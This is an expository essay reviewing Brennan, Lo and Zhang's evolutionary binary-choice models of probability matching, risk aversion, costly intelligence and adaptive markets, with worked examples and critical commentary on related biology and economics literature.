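# Brennan, Lo and Zhang's evolutionary models of bounded rationality and intelligence

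## "The Origin of Behavior" (2011): how selection can favor seemingly irrational choices

The binary-choice model describes mathematically how natural selection might shape decisions under uncertainty. Each individual in the model lives for one period, chooses once between two actions, leaves some number of offspring and dies. Thomas J. Brennan, a legal scholar, and Andrew W. Lo, a finance professor at MIT, devised the model to explain choices that economists tend to call irrational, and Ruixun Zhang later joined them in extending it. The model provides a biological basis for Lo's Adaptive Markets Hypothesis, the view that market efficiency varies over time because of competition, adaptation and selection among market participants.

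Much of economics assumes that people choose whatever best serves their own interests, but researchers have found exceptions in experiments since at least the early 1950s. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone has to guess a long series of tosses. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time. Many people instead guess heads on about 60% of the tosses and tails on the rest, which lowers their success rate to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Psychologists call this probability matching. Experimenters have reported it in fish, pigeons and bees as well as in people, so human confusion about statistics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

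The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to gamble when choosing between losses, even when this combination leaves them worse off. In *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), Brennan and Lo derive both patterns from reproduction alone, without assuming that anybody reasons, learns or has a brain.

### One life, one choice

Each individual chooses action a with probability f and action b with probability 1 − f. Action a yields a random number of offspring, xa, and action b yields a random number, xb. Offspring inherit their parent's f unchanged, so the population consists of lineages, one for each value of f between 0 and 1. The model has no sexual reproduction, mutation, learning or strategy. The probability distribution of xa and xb stays the same from one generation to the next, and individuals have no information about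 the coming season. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) later removes this restriction on information. In the basic version all risk is systematic, meaning that everyone who chooses a in a given generation has the same number of offspring.

In the paper's example, action a yields 3 offspring and action b yields none in 60% of generations, and the reverse is true in the other 40%. To maximize its average number of offspring, an individual should always choose a, which gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, against 1.2 for b.

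A lineage has different arithmetic, because its size multiplies. If it is large, a fraction f of its members choose a and the rest choose b, so in one generation it grows by the factor f·xa + (1−f)·xb. Its size after many generations is the product of all those factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and over a long run of independent seasons the average of those logarithms settles at its expected value:

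E[log(f·xa + (1−f)·xb)]

The lineage with the highest value of this expression outgrows every other lineage exponentially. Brennan and Lo call its behavior growth-optimal and write it f*. In the example, the expression is 0.6·log(3f) + 0.4·log(3(1−f)), which peaks where 0.6/f = 0.4/(1−f), at f = 0.6. The winning lineage chooses action a exactly as often as a is the right choice, which is called probability matching.

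| f | Offspring per head when a succeeds | Offspring per head when b succeeds | Average over seasons | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |

The average keeps rising up to f = 1, where the first bad season wipes out the lineage. This extinction, which the paper uses to make its result intuitive, is only part of the explanation. A large lineage with f = 0.9 survives its bad seasons and still loses to f = 0.6. A bad season shrinks it to 0.3 of its size, the next good one brings it back to only 0.81 of its original size, and good seasons outnumber bad ones by just three to two. If avoiding disaster were all that mattered, f = 0.5 would beat f = 0.6, since it never has a bad season. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* makes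 the more general point that the strategy with the highest long-run growth need not have the lowest chance of extinction.

Brennan and Lo's model also leaves out competition for space, and its lineages either grow without limit or dwindle to nothing. The biologist Steven Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, warns that limited resources make each type's success depend on how common the others are, and that the inferior type can win by chance when the difference between types is small. The ranking in the table holds if crowding removes the same share of every lineage, but it may change if crowding affects some lineages more than others.

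Matching is not the general answer, even within the model. The rule for f* has three parts:

- Always choose a if E[xa/xb] is above 1 and E[xb/xa] is below 1.
- Always choose b if E[xa/xb] is below 1 and E[xb/xa] is above 1.
- If neither ratio is below 1, randomize, using the f at which E[(xa − xb)/(f·xa + (1−f)·xb)] equals zero.

E[xa/xb] measures how well a few a-choosers would do, on average, relative to a population in which everyone else chooses b. If it exceeds 1, the all-b population would grow faster with some a-choosers in it. When both E[xa/xb] and E[xb/xa] exceed 1, the fastest-growing population includes both a-choosers and b-choosers.

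The outcome is sensitive to small changes in the example's payoffs. If the wrong choice yields 1 offspring instead of none, the two ratios are 1.93 and 1.4, so selection still favors randomizing, but f* rises to 0.7. If the wrong choice yields 2, f* reaches 1 and the whole population chooses a. Exact matching needs rather special payoffs, and the simplest case is when the wrong choice leaves no offspring at all.

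Brennan and Lo think this explains why some experiments find matching and others do not. I think the explanation is weaker than it looks. An experimenter would naturally reply that a wrong guess in a laboratory costs a few cents and has no effect on how many offspring the subject has.

"The Origin of Behavior" acknowledges that selection does not act on choices that have no effect on reproduction, and it conjectures that primitive behaviors are most likely to appear when the stakes are high. Matching in a trivial guessing game fits that conjecture badly. It makes sense only if people carry an inherited habit into settings where it is no longer useful, and the model includes no mechanism that determines when they do so.

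### Shared luck and separate luck

So far, everyone who made the same choice had the same outcome. This is systematic risk, as when a drought empties every nest in a valley. If the odds stay the same but each individual's outcome is determined separately, the risk is idiosyncratic. A predator that finds one nest and misses the next is closer to this case.

When individuals' outcomes are independent, luck averages out within each generation of a large population. About 60% of the a-choosers succeed in each generation, so a lineage that always chooses a grows by a steady factor of 1.8. A matching lineage grows by only 1.56 and soon falls behind. Because growth doesn't fluctuate between generations, mixing choices has no advantage, and the growth-optimal behavior is the same as the individually optimal one.

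Extinction is also much less likely under idiosyncratic risk. If risk is systematic, a lineage that always chooses a has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of lasting ten generations. If it is idiosyncratic, the chance that 50 such individuals all leave no offspring in the same generation is about 1 in 10²⁰.

Brennan and Lo compare the best lineage in each world. The ratio of their growth factors is 1.8/1.53, or about 1.176, and after 50 generations the population facing idiosyncratic risk is about 3,325 times larger. Any one individual choosing action a faces the same odds in both worlds, so the whole gap comes from whether neighbors get the same outcome.

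Real environments contain both shared and idiosyncratic risk, and the model can include both. Idiosyncratic luck averages out to a fixed number of offspring, which is added to the number that depends on the season. Suppose idiosyncratic luck contributes 1 offspring on average and the season adds 2 more for the right choice. The right choice then averages 3 offspring and the wrong one 1, as in the variant above, and f* is 0.7. If idiosyncratic luck contributes 2 and the season adds only 1, everyone should choose a. Selection therefore favors randomizing only when shared risk is a large part of the total.

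The contrast between the two kinds of risk may be partly due to the model's separate generations. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) studied reproduction in continuous time. They found that selection favors the same attitude to both kinds of risk under ordinary environmental variation, and favors greater aversion to shared risk only when there are disasters.

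### The price of risk

The multiplication across generations that produces matching also produces caution. Suppose one choice always yields 3 offspring, while a gamble yields 2 or 4 with equal probability and the whole lineage shares the outcome. Both average 3, but over one good and one bad generation the gamble multiplies the lineage by 2 × 4 = 8, while the sure choice multiplies it by 3 × 3 = 9. The gamble's good outcome would have to be 4.5 offspring for the two to grow equally, because 2 × 4.5 = 9.

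The gamble then averages 3.25 offspring. Brennan and Lo call the extra 0.25 an evolutionary risk premium. If the safe option yields c offspring and the gamble's bad outcome is d lower, the premium is d²/(2(c − d)). With c = 3 and d = 1, that gives 1/4. If the bad outcome is 1 offspring instead of 2, the good outcome has to be 9 and the premium rises to 2. As the bad outcome approaches zero, the premium grows without limit. In economics, a risk premium usually comes from supply and demand in a market, but this one doesn't require a market.

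Even at the break-even point, a lineage does better by splitting. If half its members take the sure 3 and half take the gamble on 2 or 4.5, it grows by a factor of about 3.06. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give a starker example in which the choice is between a sure 1 offspring and an even chance of 4 or 0.25. The population doesn't grow if everyone takes the same option, but an even split grows it by 25% a generation. They also show that individuals don't have to choose at random to get this benefit, because a population whose members differ in their fixed degree of caution will split by itself.

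Brennan and Lo link wealth to reproduction by assuming that more wealth never means fewer offspring, that people below some subsistence level have none, and that limited resources cap the number at the top. The resulting curve must be roughly S-shaped. On its upper stretch, each extra dollar adds fewer offspring than the one before, which favors the safe choice. On the lower stretch, a sure loss leaves a person with few or no offspring anyway, while a gamble keeps some chance of staying above subsistence. Shared risk still favors caution there, so the curve has to bend sharply before always gambling is growth-optimal. With a gentler bend, the growth-optimal behavior can be a mix of gambling and accepting the sure loss.

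Their example comes from two decades of surveys in MBA classes at MIT. Students first chose between a 25% chance of $1 million and a sure $240,000, and the vast majority took the sure money. They then chose between a 75% chance of losing $1 million and a sure loss of $750,000, and nearly all of them gambled. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75% chance of losing $760,000. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of gaining $250,000 and a 75% chance of losing $750,000, so the popular pair is $10,000 worse either way.

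"The Origin of Behavior" calls this pattern loss aversion. Most psychologists and economists call it the reflection effect, and use "loss aversion" for the finding that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

The S-curve is the least convincing part of the paper. It bends at a particular level of total wealth, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects seemed to switch between caution and gambling around whatever they had at the time. It would be odd if most MBA students' wealth happened to be near the bend. Because the curve depends on total wealth, Brennan and Lo predict that people with different net worth should respond differently to the same offer, which might explain why results vary between studies. The classroom choices were hypothetical, though, and the pattern disappeared when the sums were smaller. Brennan and Lo attribute that to stakes too low to affect reproduction.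 That's possible, but a theory that can explain both the pattern and its absence is hard to test without measuring the stakes in offspring, which they concede would require knowing each subject's wealth and individual curve.

### Does matching hurt the individual?

Brennan and Lo describe matching as good for the population and bad for the individual, a description biologists had been arguing about for decades. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan proposed in 1982 that selection could favor genes that leave a trait to chance. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explains the idea with rabbits on dark ground that snow covers in half of all winters. Rabbits whose coat matches the ground triple in number, and the others hold steady. Over ten typical winters, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold, while one that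 is half white and half dark every winter grows 1,024-fold. Even if dark rabbits do somewhat worse on the whole, producing some still helps the population grow. Cooper calls this "coin-flipping altruism" because the dark rabbits have poorer prospects but benefit the rest.

In 1999, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen rejected the altruism interpretation in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, building on results that three other groups published in 1995. Selection works on shares of the population, so an individual's number of offspring matters only relative to everyone else's. One offspring in a population of ten is a larger share (a tenth) than a thousand offspring in a population of a million (a thousandth).

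The 60/40 example supports his view. In a population at f = 0.6, the average individual has 1.8 offspring when a succeeds and 1.2 when b succeeds. Someone who chooses a has a 60% chance of having 3/1.8 times the average number of offspring, so their expected relative number is 0.6 × 3/1.8 = 1. Someone who chooses b has a 40% chance of having 3/1.2 times the average, and 0.4 × 3/1.2 is also 1. The b-choosers succeed less often, but fewer others have offspring when they do. These two effects cancel exactly, so neither group is making a sacrifice.

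The same calculation shows why the mixture is stable. If the population drifts to f = 0.9, choosing a is worth 0.67 on this measure and choosing b is worth 4, so selection pushes f back down.

Grafen does not dispute the mathematics. The f that maximizes long-run growth in absolute numbers also does best on average in relative numbers, measured against a population already using it. Brennan and Lo mention his interpretation in a footnote but still call matching individually suboptimal, which is true only if one counts offspring rather than shares of the population. Shares are the better measure for explaining what selection favors. But a person paid for each correct guess is not competing for a share, and does lose money by matching.

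Counting shares also has a practical drawback. Heller and Nehama point out that an individual trying to maximize its relative success would have to know what everyone else was choosing, which seems unrealistic for prehistoric people. An individual acting on an inherited f doesn't need to know this.

### What was already known

Little of the central mathematics was new in 2011. In *Evolution in a variable environment* (1990), Frank and Slatkin credit Everett Dempster with showing in 1955 that when success fluctuates over time, selection favors the type with the highest geometric mean, or equivalently the highest expected logarithm. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces related ideas to John Kelly's work on optimal gambling and to Dan Cohen's explanation of why some seeds of annual plants remain in the ground without germinating. Brennan and Lo describe their rule for f* as a generalization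 of Cooper and Kaplan's coin-flipping.

Earlier work also distinguished shared from separate luck. Frank and Slatkin split the variation in a type's success into the variation in each individual's success and the correlation between individuals. The correlation makes risk systematic. In economics, Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996) showed that selection in a random environment favors individuals who mind idiosyncratic risk less than risk that strikes everyone together.

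Few people had tried to connect what economists and biologists knew about risky choice, which the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) found surprising in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*. Brennan and Lo filled this gap, writing for readers in finance. "The Origin of Behavior" derives matching, other kinds of randomizing, risk aversion and the reflection effect from a single inherited number, and gives explicit conditions for when matching should appear and when it should break down. The paper reports no new experiment beyond the classroom surveys. Its evidence is mostly behavior that researchers had already recorded and that Brennan and Lo set out to explain, so the model's fit to that behavior is a weaker test than a successful prediction would be.

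## "An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence" (2012): what the model calls intelligence

In the 2011 model, individuals choose without any information about the coming season. *An evolutionary model of bounded rationality and intelligence* changes only this assumption, letting choices correlate with outcomes. For instance, a bird that notices rain clouds might nest on high ground more often in years when the valley floods. Brennan and Lo regard this positive correlation as a primitive form of intelligence.

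### What a correlation is worth

The main results concern idiosyncratic risk, under which the lineage with the highest average number of offspring comes to dominate the population. Let I equal 1 if an individual chooses a and 0 if it chooses b. The individual then has xb + I·(xa − xb) offspring.

If the choice is independent of the outcomes, this averages f·μa + (1−f)·μb, where μa and μb are the average yields of the two actions. If it isn't, the average also includes the covariance between I and xa − xb, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A yes-or-no choice made with probability f has a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)). The average number of offspring is therefore

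f·μa + (1−f)·μb + ρσ√(f(1−f))

where ρ is the correlation between the choice and xa − xb, and σ is the standard deviation of xa − xb.

In the 60/40 example, μa is 1.8, μb is 1.2 and σ is about 2.94. Without information, an individual does best by always choosing a, which gives an average of 1.8 offspring. With f = 0.6 and perfect correlation, the first two terms come to 1.56 and the third adds 1.44, for an average of 3. This is the maximum, because the individual makes the right choice every time. With a perfect negative correlation, the individual always makes the wrong choice and leaves no offspring.

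The growth-optimal f is now the probability that a beats b. Someone who is always right chooses a exactly when a is better, which happens 60% of the time. Any other f forces some mistakes. At f = 0.9, at least 30% of choices are a when b is better, so the correlation can't exceed 0.41 and the average can't exceed 2.1.

Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, found the same match in a model of organisms that switch between two forms in a changing environment. They measured a population's gain from having its forms track the environment as a share of the largest possible gain. This share can reach 100% only if each form is as common as the environment that suits it.

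Brennan and Lo call this probability matching, "albeit a different kind". The uninformed matcher in the 2011 model is right 52% of the time, while the informed one is always right. Uninformed matching also depends on shared risk and particular payoffs, whereas the informed f* stays at 0.6 even if the wrong choice yields 1 offspring instead of none. Informed matching therefore can't explain the guessing experiments, in which people who match are wrong almost half the time.

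A choice between two actions can have a perfect correlation of 1 only if xa − xb takes just two values, as it does here. If it takes more than two, even someone who always makes the right choice has a correlation below 1.

### Why intelligence stops short of perfect

If correlation required no resources, the lineages with the most correlation would take over. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* describes a similar general result from biology, that information can never lower an organism's expected reproductive success if acquiring it takes no resources. But eyes, memory and attention all use energy that could have gone into offspring.

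Suppose perfect correlation reduces an individual's offspring by a fixed number. In the 60/40 example, it raises the average from 1.8 to 3 before that reduction, so it is an advantage only if the reduction is less than 1.2. If the reduction is 1.3, an individual that always chooses a and never looks at the sky has more offspring on average than one that is always right.

Brennan and Lo instead deduct the cost from the correlation. The last term of the formula becomes (ρ − c(ρ))·σ√(f(1−f)), where c(ρ) is the cost of achieving correlation ρ. At f = 0.6, a full unit of correlation is worth 1.44 offspring, so the break-even cost of 1.2 offspring corresponds to a deduction of 5/6.

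This is mathematically convenient but odd. If the right choice yielded 6 offspring instead of 3, the same proportional deduction would remove twice as many offspring, and the break-even point would still be 5/6. With a fixed deduction, doubling the stakes would make intelligence worth up to 2.4 offspring. A brain presumably needs about the same amount of food either way, so a fixed deduction seems more realistic. It also allows high stakes to favor intelligence.

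The supplementary material, Text S1 and its figures, divides environments into two large regions. Selection favors always choosing the same action where intelligence carries a relatively large reproductive penalty, and informed matching where the penalty is relatively small. On the line between the two regions, any level of intelligence from zero to the maximum is equally good.

A cost proportional to the correlation produces the same pattern in the 60/40 example. The winners have perfect correlation if each unit of correlation costs less than 5/6, and no correlation if it costs more. At exactly 5/6, types with zero, partial or perfect correlation all average 1.8 offspring.

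In that case, intelligence is all or nothing. Selection can favor partial intelligence if each further improvement costs more than the last. For example, if the cost is ρ², a correlation of 0.5 costs 0.25 and a perfect correlation costs 1.

| Type | f | Correlation | Share of choices that are right | Average offspring after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.00 | 0 | 60% | 1.80 |
| Partly informed | 0.82 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.97 |
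| Always right | 0.60 | 1 | 100% | 1.56 |

The partly informed type does best, and the type that never makes a mistake does worst. Brennan and Lo describe three possible results: always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, or probability matching if the cost is "not too extreme". The best type here chooses *a* 82% of the time, although *a* is better only 60% of the time, so its behavior is at best a loose form of probability matching.

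The paper calls the winning behavior bounded rationality and describes it as an example of satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling for what is good enough. In the model, "good enough" means having the highest growth rate after costs.

Simon had something slightly different in mind. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* quotes his description of theories that include limits on "the information-processing capacities of the actor". Simon's decision makers can't work out the best option, so they stop searching when they find an acceptable one. In the binary-choice model, selection produces the exact optimum, so an economist could fairly call the result optimization with costs included. The individuals themselves optimize nothing, however. A rule that falls short of perfect accuracy can spread without anyone having calculated that greater accuracy wasn't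 worthwhile, and in this sense the model gives bounded rationality an evolutionary origin.

### Can different levels of intelligence coexist?

Brennan and Lo argue that when the cost of intelligence depends on other biological and environmental factors, several levels of intelligence will "almost certainly" share the same maximum growth rate and can therefore coexist. In the boundary case above, for example, individuals with no information and individuals with perfect information both average 1.8.

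But that tie is fragile. If one lineage grows 1% faster per generation, its size relative to the other increases about 145-fold over 500 generations. Adding more factors to the cost function doesn't by itself make ties likely, because a function of many variables can have a single peak just as easily as a function of one. Under idiosyncratic risk, the basic model also gives rare types no advantage that would help them recover when they fall behind.

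The paper's abstract explains coexistence better by linking it to "varying environmental conditions". If perfect correlation reduces offspring by 1 in one valley and by 1.4 in the next, selection favors it in the first and ignorance in the second. Both types then survive in the wider population even if their growth rates differ, provided they don't all compete in the same place.

### When the season is shared

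Information is worth more under systematic risk. In the 60/40 example, the best uninformed lineage grows by a factor of 1.53 per generation, and a lineage with a perfect signal grows by a factor of 3, a difference of 0.673 in natural logarithms.

This number, 0.673, is the Shannon entropy of a 60/40 event, a standard measure of uncertainty (−0.6·log 0.6 − 0.4·log 0.4, using natural logarithms). It does not depend on the number of offspring, so a perfect signal would still add 0.673 if the right choice yielded 30 offspring instead of 3.

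Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005), in *The fitness value of information*, had already derived this result for essentially the same two-action model, building on John Kelly's work on gambling. They define the fitness value of information as the most fitness a lineage could give up for the information without being selected against. In the example, a lineage facing shared risk could give up 49% of its offspring every season for a perfect signal and still grow as fast as a lineage without the signal. Under idiosyncratic risk the figure is 40%, or 1.2 offspring out of 3, which decision theorists would call the value of the information to one individual. Brennan and Lo do not list the paper in their references.

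The match with entropy depends on a wrong choice being fatal. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a later paper also called *The fitness value of information*, examined milder mistakes and showed that a signal's value to a lineage is at most its mutual information with the environment (how much it reduces uncertainty), and is often less. If a wrong choice in the 60/40 example yields 1 offspring, a perfect signal adds 0.385 to logarithmic growth. If it yields 2, the signal adds only 0.162. The signal is equally informative whether a wrong choice yields 0, 1 or 2 offspring, but the lineage gains less from it when mistakes are milder.

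Using correlation as the measure has a bigger problem when signals are imperfect. Suppose a signal is right 80% of the time in either kind of season, and wrong choices are again fatal. The outcome then depends heavily on whether everyone receives the same signal.

| Behavior when seasons are shared | Correlation between choice and season | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, choose a 60% of the time | 0 | 1.53 |
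| Same signal for everyone, always followed | 0.59 | 0 |
| Same signal for everyone, followed most of the time | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| Separate signal for each individual, always followed | 0.59 | 2.40 |
| Perfect signal | 1 | 3.00 |

A lineage that always follows a common signal dies out the first time the signal is wrong. It does better if 86% of its members choose *a* after a signal for *a* and 73% choose *b* after a signal for *b*. This hedging lowers the correlation and raises the growth rate.

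If individuals read the season separately and make independent mistakes, 80% of them are right in every season, and always following the signal is best. The separate signals add 0.450 to logarithmic growth, compared with 0.186 for the common signal. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, proved more generally that the average fitness gain from individually sensed signals exceeds their mutual information.

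Two lineages with the same correlation of 0.59 can therefore have growth factors of 0 and 2.40. Brennan and Lo's statement that the most highly correlated individuals will dominate is correct for idiosyncratic risk, the setting in which they make it. It doesn't hold for shared risk, where selection also depends on whether individuals make their mistakes together.

Chatterjee and colleagues' model is another reason not to rely on one measure. As they made a simulated antibiotic deadlier to growing cells, the mutual information between the cells' states and the environment kept rising, but the population's gain, by their normalized measure, peaked and then fell.

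### Is it a definition of intelligence?

*An evolutionary model of bounded rationality and intelligence* words its definition in at least four ways:

- "any ability of an individual to increase its genetic success"
- "behavior that increases the probability of reproductive success"
- "any behavior that is positively correlated with reproductive success"
- correlation between an individual's actions and its reproductive success, which is the version in the mathematics.

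These are not equivalent. The first would include thick fur, and the second would include always choosing a in the 60/40 example, since it leads to more offspring than always choosing b. Under the fourth, always choosing a shows no intelligence, because a choice that never varies can't be correlated with anything.

The paper's examples blur the distinction further. Eyesight and hearing fit the mathematics well, because they help an animal choose differently in different circumstances. But Brennan and Lo say these senses are highly correlated with reproductive success, which is equally true of lungs. They also mention chemical repellents and physical force as ways of fending off predators. Being able to produce a repellent raises the average number of offspring whichever action the animal chooses, so it belongs in μa and μb. Only the decision to spray when a predator is near could contribute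 to ρ.

The correlation version is the most defensible, because it separates intelligence from traits that are useful regardless of what an individual chooses. It is still very broad. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues discuss desert plants whose seeds could adjust their chance of germinating in response to cues about a coming drought, and such seeds would count as intelligent. It is also narrow, since only offspring matter, so a couple who carefully and successfully planned to have no children would be showing the opposite of intelligence.

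Computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, proposed one that avoids both problems. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The goal can be anything, but the range is essential. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they exclude skill at dealing with "one fixed and known environment". A creature that always chooses correctly between a valley and a plateau, but can do nothing else, has the maximum intelligence in Brennan and Lo's model and very little by Legg and Hutter's standard.

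Legg and Hutter's definition combines performance across environments into one number, giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this weighting.

The two definitions are closer on cost. Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to put resource limits into a definition of intelligence. Brennan and Lo also leave them out of theirs. In their model, ρ measures how well choices track outcomes, and the cost only determines how much intelligence selection favors. Under both definitions, an agent's intelligence depends on its results in its surroundings, not on what happens inside it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accordingly classes Legg and Hutter's definition as a relationship between agent and environment.

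Brennan and Lo start with mindless choices because they want to know what can arise from those alone. Earlier evolutionary models in economics often began with individuals who maximized utility or followed trading strategies, and so assumed some of the goal-seeking that needed explaining. Brennan and Lo point to bacteria, which forage together and communicate chemically although no single bacterium has a mind. They also cite Simon's example of an ant crossing sand, rocks and grass, whose complicated path may be due more to the terrain than to the ant.

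This is a good argument for a simple model but a weaker one for using the word "intelligence". Simon's example is a caution against crediting the ant with complexity that comes from the ground it walks on. A correlation between behavior and outcomes can't show how much credit the ant deserves, because the correlation would be the same whether the ant had worked out a route or merely followed the slope.

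## "The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis" (2024): extensions, tests and the step to markets

Lo proposed the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis as an alternative to the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information. Lo argues that investors are intelligent but fallible, and that a market's efficiency depends on who is trading and how much conditions have changed.

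The 2024 monograph by Lo and Zhang develops this idea over 20 chapters and roughly 800 pages. It opens with the binary-choice model, adds mutation and group selection, and derives behaviors such as risk aversion and bounded rationality. One chapter studies specialization, sacrifice and coordination by letting an individual's choice affect other individuals' offspring. A shorter part covers the brain and traders' emotions. The second half covers markets, hedge funds, corporate culture and regulation. Many chapters grew out of journal papers, which give the full mathematics.

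### Mutation and the "optimal degree of irrationality"

In the basic model, offspring always inherit their parent's f. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Brennan, Lo and Zhang, 2018) gives each offspring a small probability ε of behaving differently from its parent.

Their main example has two types, one that always chooses a and one that always chooses b. Only those choosing a leave offspring for a spell of T generations on average, then only those choosing b do, and so on. Without mutation, both types soon die out. With mutation, a few members of each generation make the choice that leaves no offspring now but will be the only one that does after the next switch.

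When the environment switches, only the newest mutants (a share ε of the population) have offspring. In each of the other T − 1 generations, only those that did not mutate (a share 1 − ε) have offspring. Over one spell of T generations, the population achieves a fraction ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) of the growth it would have had if everyone had chosen correctly. This fraction is largest when ε = 1/T, so the population grows fastest when it mutates at the same rate as the environment changes.

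If spells last 20 generations, the best mutation rate is 5%. A population with that rate grows about 2.3 times as much per spell as one with a rate of 1%, and 6.5 times as much as one with a rate of 20%. Tossing a coin in every generation would also prevent extinction, but it would waste half the population each time and achieve only about a millionth of the possible growth per spell.

Brennan and colleagues call this the optimal degree of irrationality. "Irrational" here means only that a mutant is unsuited to current conditions, not that it has reasoned badly, since no individual in the model reasons.

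The result also holds only if the environment switches between regimes. If the odds stay the same from one generation to the next, mutation cannot raise the growth rate. In simulations of eight environments, the best mutation rate fell to zero when both regimes favored the same or similar behavior, and nearly to zero in some cases where one regime was much shorter than the other.

The paper extends the result to business, suggesting that a stable industry such as car manufacturing should have few new entrants and a volatile one such as hedge funds should have many. It gives no data on either industry. The comparison is also loose, because mutation in the model is random, whereas people who start hedge funds usually think they know where they can make a profit.

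### Groups that share a risk

Biologists have argued for decades about group selection, the idea that natural selection can favor traits because they help a group rather than the individuals who have them. In *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (2014), Zhang, Brennan and Lo argue that something like it can arise when individuals merely share risks.

Their example is an island where the number of offspring depends on the weather and the terrain. Each factor equals 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the other. Individuals choose between farming and mining, and they inherit their probability of farming and how much each occupation exposes them to each factor. Only a lineage's overall exposure matters for its growth.

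A lineage that depends entirely on the weather and one that depends equally on weather and terrain both average 1.5 offspring. But the balanced lineage has steadier results, so its long-run growth factor is higher, at 1.46 compared with 1.41. After 100 generations, it is about 19 times larger.

Individuals can balance their dependence on the two factors in several ways. Those whose farming depends equally on both factors can always farm, and those whose mining depends equally on both can always mine. Others can mix the two occupations when each depends more on a different factor. These lineages all grow at the same rate, and an observer would see a group of farmers, a group of miners and some people who do both.

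The model explains why individuals exposed to the same risks may come to look coordinated, and why a sudden change in conditions can make a whole population start behaving alike. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a primitive form of herding. They also conclude that explaining altruism and cooperation does not strictly require a separate theory of group selection. The model does not support a conclusion that broad, because its individuals never interact, so none of them can help another or make a sacrifice for another's benefit.

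### How selection can imitate Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, each hypothesis gains or loses credibility according to how well it predicted the evidence. In *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, Lo and Zhang (2021) find that natural selection follows the same arithmetic.

Suppose two lineages from the earlier example start at equal size, one with f = 0.6 and the other with f = 0.9. In a season when a succeeds, they grow by factors of 1.8 and 2.7. In a season when b succeeds, the factors are 1.2 and 0.3. After one season of each kind, the 0.6 lineage makes up 73% of the population. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a statistician who initially considers a coin equally likely to have a 60% or a 90% chance of heads. After seeing one head and one tail, the statistician should assign a probability of 73% to the 60% coin. A lineage's share of the population corresponds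 to a belief, and its number of offspring corresponds to the evidence. Lo and Zhang note that other researchers had already noticed this.

Their own result concerns how individuals respond to information. Suppose people know the past weather and can shelter by a river, which is safe only in sunshine, or on a plateau, which is safe only in rain. If wrong choices are fatal and everyone shares the same weather, the winning lineage chooses the river with a probability equal to the chance of sunshine given the past weather. A Bayesian who wanted to maximize the expected logarithm of offspring would do the same. The paper describes this behavior as only resembling Bayesian inference, because no individual calculates a probability. The result doesn't explain where the behavior came from, since selection can spread a good response to the weather only if some lineage already has it.

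The paper also explains why a short memory can be useful. In a simulation of 30,000 generations, individuals predicted the next state of the environment by averaging recent ones. When the environment drifted, old observations misled them. Under most of the conditions tested, the best memory covered only the last one or two states, even though a longer memory carried no penalty.

Lo and Zhang also revise the 2012 definition of intelligence. Under shared risk, they divide a lineage's growth into three parts: choosing the action that is better on average, varying the choice with circumstances, and limiting risk. The last part accounts for whether a lineage's members all make their mistakes together, which the 2012 measure did not. The formula is an approximation that uses the ratio of the two actions' offspring, so it fails when one action can leave no offspring, as in the paper's example of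 the river and the plateau.

### Testing the model in the laboratory

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, describe their experiment as the first test of the 2011 model. They recruited 82 volunteers at MIT and had each guess 200 times whether a computer would show a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt. One of the two appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, worth five cents each. A wrong guess earned some participants nothing and others one virtual dollar.

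Under either payment scheme, a participant who wants the most money should always guess the likelier picture. But in the evolutionary model, if virtual dollars were offspring and everyone shared the same luck, f* would be 0.7 when a wrong guess earns nothing and 1 when it earns one dollar.

The researchers dropped seven people who seemed not to be paying attention and ignored everyone's first 50 guesses. Among the remaining 75 participants, those whose wrong guesses earned nothing did randomize more (p = 0.022). This supports the model, because a correct guess earned these participants ten cents more than a wrong one, compared with five cents more for the others. If people simply took more care when more money was at stake, the group with the larger difference should have randomized less.

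Few people matched exactly, though. The median participant was right 64.5% of the time, while exact matching would give 58% and always guessing the likelier picture would give 70%. The median score corresponds to choosing the likelier picture on about 86% of guesses.

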